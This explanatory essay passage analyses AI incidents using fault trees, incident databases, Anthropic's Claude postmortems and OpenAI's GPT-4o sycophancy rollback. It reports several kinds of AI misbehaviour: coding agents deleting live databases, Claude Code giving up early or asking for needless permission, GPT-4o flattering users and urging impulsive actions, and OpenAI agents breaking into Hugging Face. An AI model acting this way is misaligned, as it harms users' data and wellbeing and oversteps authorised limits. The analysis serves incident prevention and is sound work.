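If the events are independent, the probability that neither B nor C is present is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. At least one is present with probability 0.24, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024, or about one job in 42. Adding the probabilities of the two minimal cut sets gives 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025, which is slightly too high because it counts jobs with all three events twice.

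Birnbaum importance expresses the counterfactual test as a probability by measuring how much the top event depends on one basic event. The analyst computes the risk with that event certain, computes it again with the event impossible, and subtracts. If B is certain, the risk is 0.1. If B is impossible, the command can get through only with the exposed credential, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. B's importance is therefore 0.095. This is also the probability that the agent makes the attempt and there is no exposed credential, in which case the outcome depends on B alone.

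| Event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk if the firm eliminates the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent attempts the command | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B: open permission | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| C: exposed credential | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.020 |

A has by far the highest importance because it belongs to every cut set. Lowering its probability by one percentage point reduces the risk by 0.0024, about two and a half times as much as the same change to B. A firm that looked only at this column would spend its money on improving the agent's behavior.

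But Birnbaum importance leaves out how likely the event itself is and how far a repair can reduce it. The firm can close a permission completely, which cuts the risk from 0.024 to 0.005, or by 79%. Nobody knows how to reduce a language model's destructive attempts to zero. Halving them would cut the risk to 0.012, and the firm would have to cut them by about four-fifths to match the effect of closing the permission. So B is probably the better first repair, despite its lower score. Once B is closed, the command can get through only with the credential, so removing the credential would eliminate the remaining risk.

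All this relies on the events being independent, which is often a poor assumption. Suppose teams that leave permissions open also write vaguer instructions, so the agent attempts the command with probability 0.3 when B is present and 0.05 when it is absent. A's overall probability is still 0.1, but the risk is now 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.062, more than two and a half times the earlier figure. The calculation also assumes that an agent without permission won't search for a credential.

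After an incident, the investigator wants to know which combination of events happened. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) connects fault trees with Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation for this purpose. If the logs show A and B but not C, the combination was A and B. If they show all three, neither B nor C passes the simple counterfactual test, as with the agent and the script that deleted the same table.

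Outsiders rarely have such logs, and they have even less evidence for the probabilities. Press reports cover jobs that went wrong, so they don't show how many similar jobs went well. For most public incidents, an analyst can justify the gates and the cut sets but would have to invent the probabilities.

### Using language models to find causes at scale

Drawing trees by hand for thousands of incidents would take years. As a faster alternative, *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024), a four-week course project, demonstrated how language models could process incident reports and infer potential causes, much as engineers in other fields do in root cause analysis. Mylius hoped that pooling the results would show where to concentrate on prevention, provided that users gave "due consideration to its capabilities and shortcomings". One unavoidable shortcoming is that a model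 that reads only a press report can suggest a cause the reporter missed but has no further evidence that the suggestion is right.

Models can also get the logic of a tree wrong. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes a small test with Microsoft's Copilot. The system needed at least two of its three components, A, B and C, to work, so it would fail if A and B, A and C, or B and C failed. Copilot's tree left out the third pair, so an engineer who trusted it would have underestimated the risk. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 126 fault trees, used models to draft most of its trees, but the models were given expert examples and human experts reviewed the results.

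Mylius later built a tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), that assigns incidents to fixed categories. Its output is easier to check than a fault tree. One request to Anthropic's Claude summarises an incident and classifies its cause, and a second rates the harm. The second request leaves out the original reports' commentary because Mylius found that this commentary contributed to errors. His spot checks suggested that the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. He advised readers to treat any trends as "illustrative".

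MIT publishes the results as the AI Incident Tracker. Its causal labels record whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. MIT's *Incident Overview* reports that about half of all incidents are labeled "intentional" and only 2% "pre-deployment". The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with GMF, where common labels such as "distributional bias" and "limited dataset" describe problems that usually begin in development. The categories are also broad. Facebook's mistranslation and a furniture firm's deleted table could both count as unintentional acts by an AI after deployment, though they need different fixes.

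MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on final labels. All eight language models tested matched the final causal labels more often than the reviewers had matched each other.

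That comparison makes the models look better than they are. If two reviewers agree on 70% of labels and settle each disagreement by choosing one reviewer's answer, each reviewer matches the final labels 85% of the time on average. A model that scores 75% would be above the reviewers' 70% agreement with each other but below the average reviewer's 85%. MIT also acknowledges that ten incidents is a very small sample, and it plans a larger study.

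Causes seem to be harder to classify than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and checked its coders' agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for kinds of harm but only moderate for the ways in which the systems failed. It is higher among people with a company's internal records. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers relabelled 31 incidents from a service that runs AI models, and their agreement on root causes was 0.89. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.930, though this was the best result from several rounds of labelling. Better evidence and simpler categories probably each explain part of the gap. The engineers had only four categories, such as "infrastructure failures". Even high agreement doesn't show that the labels are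 accurate, since two people who read the same mistaken article can easily agree on the wrong cause.

### From plausible causes to tested ones

Journalists decide which incidents enter these collections. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. The number of recorded incidents may rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because reporters have become more interested in them.

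In their own example, they searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase must come from three entries that each describe many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The other nine entries for 2025 were six individual cases and three reports of safety tests.

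Even when reporters cover an incident, they may get it wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had language models compare 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76, mostly to fix a number, date or model name, and found two that conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

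Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify incidents differently. That policy is sensible for an archive, but it makes a count of causes depend partly on who did the labelling. When a report named several causes, Wang and colleagues labelled the one closest to the agent's decision, so they recorded a deletion from the wrong database as "wrong target". Someone investigating the company might have labelled the same case as poor access control.

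Defenders of incident databases accept most of this but reply that patterns are still useful. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that prevention requires knowing how AI leads to harm in practice as well as in theory, and that hundreds of real incidents provide that knowledge. Mengesha and colleagues compare the work to epidemiology, which also relies on incomplete reports. They estimate how many people a system could have harmed separately from how many it did harm, and they don't classify a trend when the evidence is too weak. A constant reporting bias affects trends less than totals, but press interest in AI has varied considerably.

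The reply is most convincing where a pattern points to a neglected cause. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agents were doing what their users had asked and missed an ordinary hazard. Because the press covers incidents selectively, 62 in 72 is a poor estimate of the share among all incidents. It is still good evidence that defences against hostile instructions, which have attracted much of the research, would not prevent a large class of accidents.

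Wang and colleagues also tested the causes that reports named. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. Reports blamed the setup, in which the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers recreated the situation offline in two versions, one with the shared database and one in which the tests used a temporary database. Agents running on current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it. The difference between the two rates is the same kind of quantity as Birnbaum importance, but it comes from measurements instead of assumed probabilities.

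In 89% of 108 such replications, the reported harm occurred at least sometimes. Agents built on five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the blamed cause and in at most 1% without it. The low rate without the cause deserves less weight, because the researchers designed the comparison copies so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm. The rate with the cause is more informative because it shows how often a current model encounters the hazard and fails to avoid it. But it does not establish what happened at Replit, where a different model may have been running with instructions that the researchers never saw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators would need to settle such cases, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and most of this information stays with the companies.

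## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: three faults at the same time

Even a company with the logs, the code and the model can need weeks to find out why its system is getting worse. In early August 2025, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults that overlapped. All three arose in serving, the software and hardware that run a finished model for its users, whereas the flattery problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o that April began in training.

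### What went wrong

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Faulty word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
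| Platforms | All three | Anthropic's own only | Anthropic's own only |
| Share of requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Repair | Fix from 4 September | Rollback by 2 September | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The misrouting sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, which would let Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Users got worse answers, and Anthropic does not explain why servers meant for long inputs handled short ones badly. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. This contributing factor would have been harmless without the routing error, but it made misrouting up to twenty times as common. Routing was also "sticky",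 so once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably get the follow-up questions too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a rollout of its serving software for 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1. The dates in the notice match this fault. Anthropic undid the rollout for Opus 4.1 on 28 August, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September.

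The fault in word choice had a longer history. The serving software picks each of Claude's next tokens at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found that this could happen because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, which let two parts of the program rank different tokens first. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, "because we believed we'd solved the root cause".

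The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. The harm required both the compiler flaw and the removal of the workaround, so each passes the counterfactual test. The engineers had been right about the mismatch, but that did not rule out other faults.

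They isolated the flaw with a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, so it is unclear whether that model ever had it, but undoing the change there as well was a sensible precaution.

### Why diagnosis took weeks

The first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Willison noted that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, so a company has some reason to discount them. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

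Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so customers could give conflicting but accurate reports about the same model. Misrouting, for example, peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service and 0.18% on Bedrock, and it affected fewer than four requests in a million on Vertex AI.

When faults overlap, a successful repair can also look like a failure. After Anthropic's rollback stopped the corrupted output on 2 September, Sonnet 4 requests could still be misrouted. An engineer who judged the rollback by total complaints might have concluded that it had failed. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, listed only misrouting and faulty word choice on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later.

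In hindsight, each fault could have been studied alone, because Bedrock had only the misrouting, Opus 4.1 only the corrupted output, and Haiku 3.5 only the faulty word choice. Comparing models and platforms separately would have distinguished the faults much faster than looking at Claude as a whole, but nobody knew beforehand that there were three. Even on a single model, the compiler flaw was hard to pin down because it appeared or vanished depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

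Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic says detailed public reports from users helped isolate the problems.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and it admits relying too heavily on noisy tests. It doesn't say how much worse the answers became, and it reports the proportions affected only for the misrouting, so outsiders can't work out which fault did the most damage.

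### How an average hides a small fault

A hypothetical example shows how a noisy test can miss a fault. Suppose a model answers 80% of requests correctly, but a routing error sends 1% of them to a server where it answers only 40% correctly. The overall rate falls by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 79.6%. In a 500-question benchmark, about five questions would go to the wrong server, and about two correct answers would be lost. If each question independently has an 80% chance of success, chance alone typically moves the score by about nine answers.

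To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, an engineer needs roughly this many requests in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

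| Comparison | Success rates | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the error, 1% misrouted | 80% and 79.6% | about 158,000 |
| Before and after the error, 16% misrouted | 80% and 73.6% | about 680 |
| Normal and misrouted requests | 80% and 40% | about 20 |

The 16% row uses the real share from Anthropic's worst hour, but the success rates are still invented. The row suggests why the same error could go unnoticed for weeks and then cause a burst of complaints.

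The comparison in the last row is much easier because the healthy requests, 99% of the total, no longer dilute the failures. A random sample of 2,000 requests would include only about 20 misrouted ones. But the engineer needs a log of which server handled each request, and a reason to sort by server instead of by chip, customer or time of day. Someone who tries 100 groupings at 5% significance should expect about five false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.05% corrects for this and raises the requirement only to about 47 requests per group. So sorting is worthwhile even when the engineer has no idea where the fault lies, provided the logs record the right details.

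### Loud and quiet failures in production

Claude's faults were unlike most incidents that cloud engineers deal with. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, engineers at Microsoft classified all 156 high-severity incidents on a large model-serving platform between April and June 2025. They used incident tickets, postmortems and activity logs to assign each incident one of four causes. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and most of these were timeouts or exhausted resources. Infrastructure accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operational failures, such as misconfigured alerts, for 4%.

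All of those incidents produced an error code, and automated monitoring caught 74% of them before a customer complained. Only about five of the 156 involved invalid output from a misconfigured model, the category most similar to Claude's stray Thai characters. The engineers had left out low-severity incidents, which would probably have included a fault that slightly worsens 1% of answers.

Quiet failures are much more common in another collection. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a model that writes answers from them. They took 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers coded each incident by the boundary between components where it began:

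- retrieval of documents: 25.3%
- generation of text: 20.7%
- use of tools: 19.3%
- orchestration, which coordinates the components: 18.7%
- integration, such as mismatched data formats: 16.0%

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong output. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one system, a rebuild of the search index left 40% of the retrieved documents irrelevant, and nobody noticed for eleven days.

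The 51% is not a reliable estimate for AI systems in general. The company reports came from only a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly from two popular frameworks. Paul and Nandy also required a documented cause, which excluded quiet failures that nobody explained. They tested a possible remedy, automatic quality checks between components, by introducing faults into their own six-part system. The checks caught 73% of the quiet failures, but the researchers knew which faults to expect.

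Both studies assign one main category to each incident, which discards contributing factors. When several causes applied, the Microsoft engineers chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident's summary. Under their rules, the same corrupted output from Claude could count as a model configuration failure if the summary began with the strange characters, or as an operational failure if it began with the rollout.

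The rule also distorts the totals. Missing telemetry and misconfigured alerts belong to the operational category, which contains only six of the 156 incidents (4%), yet monitoring was not the first to detect 41 of them. Monitoring gaps probably contributed to some of those 41 but were left out of the classification. A manager who based a budget on the 4% figure would spend too little on detection. Paul and Nandy lose less information because they separately record patterns, such as quiet degradation and errors that spread between components, and can assign more than one to an incident.

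### Claude Code in 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Seven months later it had to explain another decline in quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again describes three overlapping problems, this time in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March, it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool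 calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Most of the 2025 weaknesses recurred. Each change affected different users at different times, so it again looked as if quality had declined broadly and inconsistently. At first, neither evaluations nor employees' own use reproduced the faults. Many employees were running a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce. One suppressed it in most command-line sessions, much as the old workaround had hidden the compiler flaw. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

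The change in reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic had tested medium effort, found it slightly less capable and much faster, and told users about the switch, but it misjudged how much they would mind the loss in capability.

Engineers found the harm from the length limit by ablation, removing one line of the instructions at a time and rerunning the tests. One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop on two models. If that means three points from a starting rate of 80%, detecting it reliably takes about 2,900 answers per version, which may be why weeks of earlier testing had found nothing. Ablation is a counterfactual test, so it can miss two lines that each do the same damage, because removing one leaves the other in place. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions, and to have more of its staff use the public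 version.

Some of the best outside evidence came from a customer. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, drew on an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions, in which cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. AMD could study its own sessions without the privacy limits that Anthropic's engineers face.

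However, Laurenzo dated the decline to about February, before any of the changes that Anthropic named. Fortune (2026) also quoted a user who doubted that the company had dealt with every issue. Laurenzo may have misdated the decline, a fault that nobody has found may have caused it, or it may have had no single cause. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) concluded that similar complaints about OpenAI's coding agent had no single cause. The Codex team found gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems, but no large fault.

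## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025: changes that did harm in combination

Claude's misrouting affected only some requests, so engineers could compare them with the rest. OpenAI had a harder problem in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. Comparing the old and new versions could show that the update was at fault, but not which of its changes was responsible.

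Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts don't justify it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, describes nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April version was in general use for less than a week, so it probably doesn't account for most of these cases.

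### What changed in training

OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's longer post of 2 May to a good outage postmortem.

The longer post explains how OpenAI builds such updates. Engineers first train a base model to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

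The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published how the reward signals were weighted or what the primary one measures.

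An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the weighted average of the two:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

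If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight on approval, training can still favour the honest answer after either change alone but favour flattery after both.

### Why the release went ahead

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against good scores. It relied on the scores and released the update.

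Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a formal finding. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if nobody had recognised the flattery, but if the responsible team had recognised it, the company also needed to give that team the power to stop a release.

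The A/B test was also a poor check for flattery. Four employees said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and a model that had learned to please people would do well in a test of whether they liked it. As with the software and the operator at Tempe, the two safeguards were not independent.

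OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback reversed every change at once, so it did not show which one mattered. It also left some of the flattery in place. The restored version dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

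### The feedback loop

The usual explanation for sycophancy is a feedback loop in which users approve of agreeable answers, their approval becomes a reward, and training on that reward makes the model more agreeable. OpenAI's account supports some steps in this loop better than others.

| Link | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Users approve of agreeable answers | Says that feedback "can sometimes favor" them, without figures |
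| Approval becomes reward | States that it added ratings as a reward signal |
| The reward makes the model more agreeable | Calls this likely, without a test of that signal alone |
| Ratings of the flattering model train a later one | None |

Outside research on the first link is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three public collections in which people chose between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a second collection and only 1.5 in a third, whose organisers had recruited people from five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But when users made invalid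 moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country collection. Chatbot Arena is probably the closer comparison to ChatGPT, whose thumbs ratings also come from ordinary users, although choosing between two answers differs from rating one.

A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method of turning people's judgements into rewards. It derives a condition for the third link, which is that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question flatter the user. If flattering answers make up 50% of the highest-scoring ones, training will make flattery more common. If they make up 20%, training will make it rarer, even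 though some flattering answers score well.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar link by training a small model with rewards from an automated judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a judge that emphasised it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies whose judge emphasised the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for the other copies. The gap grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a bias towards agreement, but its rewards did not come from users.

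Other evidence suggests that part of the problem begins earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three families of open models after each stage of training. Two kinds of sycophancy, validating users and avoiding direct advice, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were rewarded for approval. This weakens the case for user feedback as a general explanation of sycophancy. The finding is less useful for explaining why the April update flattered people more than the trained version before it.

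Nobody has shown that ratings of the flattering GPT-4o were used to train its successor, which would have closed the loop. Commercial decisions can have a similar effect without those ratings. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

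### Dividing the blame between two changes

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part", although each had looked beneficial alone. To test such a claim, engineers would train versions with every combination of the changes. This is a factorial test, and two changes need four versions. With invented figures for a new reward and a new memory feature, the rates of flattering answers might be:

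| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 5% | 7% |
| New reward | 6% | 25% |

The new reward alone adds 1 percentage point, and the new memory alone adds 2. If their effects simply added up, the combined version would flatter in 8% of answers. It flatters in 25%, and the extra 17 points are the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present.

An investigator who starts from the finished model and removes one change at a time gets a different answer. Removing the new reward lowers the rate of flattery from 25% to 7%, so the reward seems responsible for 18 points. Removing the new memory instead lowers it to 6%, so the memory seems responsible for 19. These add up to 37 points, although the rate rose by only 20, because this method counts the interaction between the two changes twice.

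Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a way to avoid this in 1953, as a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. The analyst adds the changes in every possible order, notes how much each one contributes when it arrives, and takes the average:

| Order | New reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward first | 6 − 5 = 1 | 25 − 6 = 19 |
| Memory first | 25 − 7 = 18 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
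| Average (Shapley value) | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 20 points because each change gets its own effect plus half the interaction.

Shapley values are less useful for choosing a repair. The new reward has a Shapley value of 9.5, but removing it cuts flattery by 18 points, and no available repair cuts flattery by 9.5. The values also depend on how the analyst counts changes. If the memory feature consists of two parts that have no effect unless both are present, an analyst who lists them separately has three changes instead of two. Each then has a Shapley value of about 6.7, so the reward's value falls from 9.5 although the model is the same.

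Factors can also interact to reduce harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by adding text before users' questions. A short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, and a long conversation consistent with that user raised it by about 1.7 points. When the profile and then the conversation came before the question, agreement rose by only 3.53 points. The conversation may have repeated what was in the profile, or weakened the profile's effect by separating it from the question.

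That experiment needed no training, so the researchers could test 13 combinations of text. A full factorial test of training changes doubles in size with each added change, so five changes need 32 versions and ten need 1,024. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs with the same recipe can produce slightly different models. Collecting more answers from one run can't separate the effect of a change from that chance variation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could do 40 runs because their model had about three billion parameters, and results at that size may not hold for a much larger model.

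Ablation, which Anthropic used on Claude Code's instructions, needs only 11 versions for ten changes. It would have identified both harmful changes in the invented case, though it can miss two changes that each do the same damage. Engineers can also train a selected fraction of the combinations if they assume that most interactions are negligible. Stopping a bad release takes much less testing, since one sycophancy test of the combined model would have revealed the 25%.

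OpenAI has not published figures of this kind, so its claim about combined changes remains a hypothesis. Each change looked beneficial alone, but this is weak support for the claim because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. One change could have caused most of the flattery and still have looked like an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe something closer to a single main cause. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

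### What OpenAI promised, and whether flattery declined

In its May post, OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try updates early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities.

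OpenAI's own figures show much less sycophancy in its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. These results are preliminary, and they may overstate the improvement if the tests used a scoring method similar to the one used in training.

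In independent tests, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT flattered less and pushed back more than GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The researchers used simulated conversations likely to provoke sycophancy, so ordinary users would presumably see less of it. About two months earlier, they had run the same prompts through OpenAI's interface for developers and got nearly opposite results for GPT-5, so a result for a named model may not hold for long.

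There is little sign that sycophancy is steadily declining across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found a small upward trend since 2024 that could be due to chance. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), where higher scores mean more sycophancy, Google's Gemini models scored 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5 and 1.48 in 3.0. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight but also made them colder. Astra's rate of failures through coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

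The answer also depends on the measure. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, which checks whether models give in when users dispute facts, and the least sycophantic on another, which checks how they give personal advice. GPT-5 still did poorly on the personal-advice benchmark. Results also vary by subject. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

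It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would now block a launch over flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. The company introduced them after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The card emphasises whether models respect security boundaries and stay within their authorised scope.

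### Tracing the goblins

One of the personalities that OpenAI later offered, "Nerdy", led the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to one reward signal and gives more evidence than the company published about flattery.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. These shares imply that mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Part of the difference came from the personality's instructions to use playful language.

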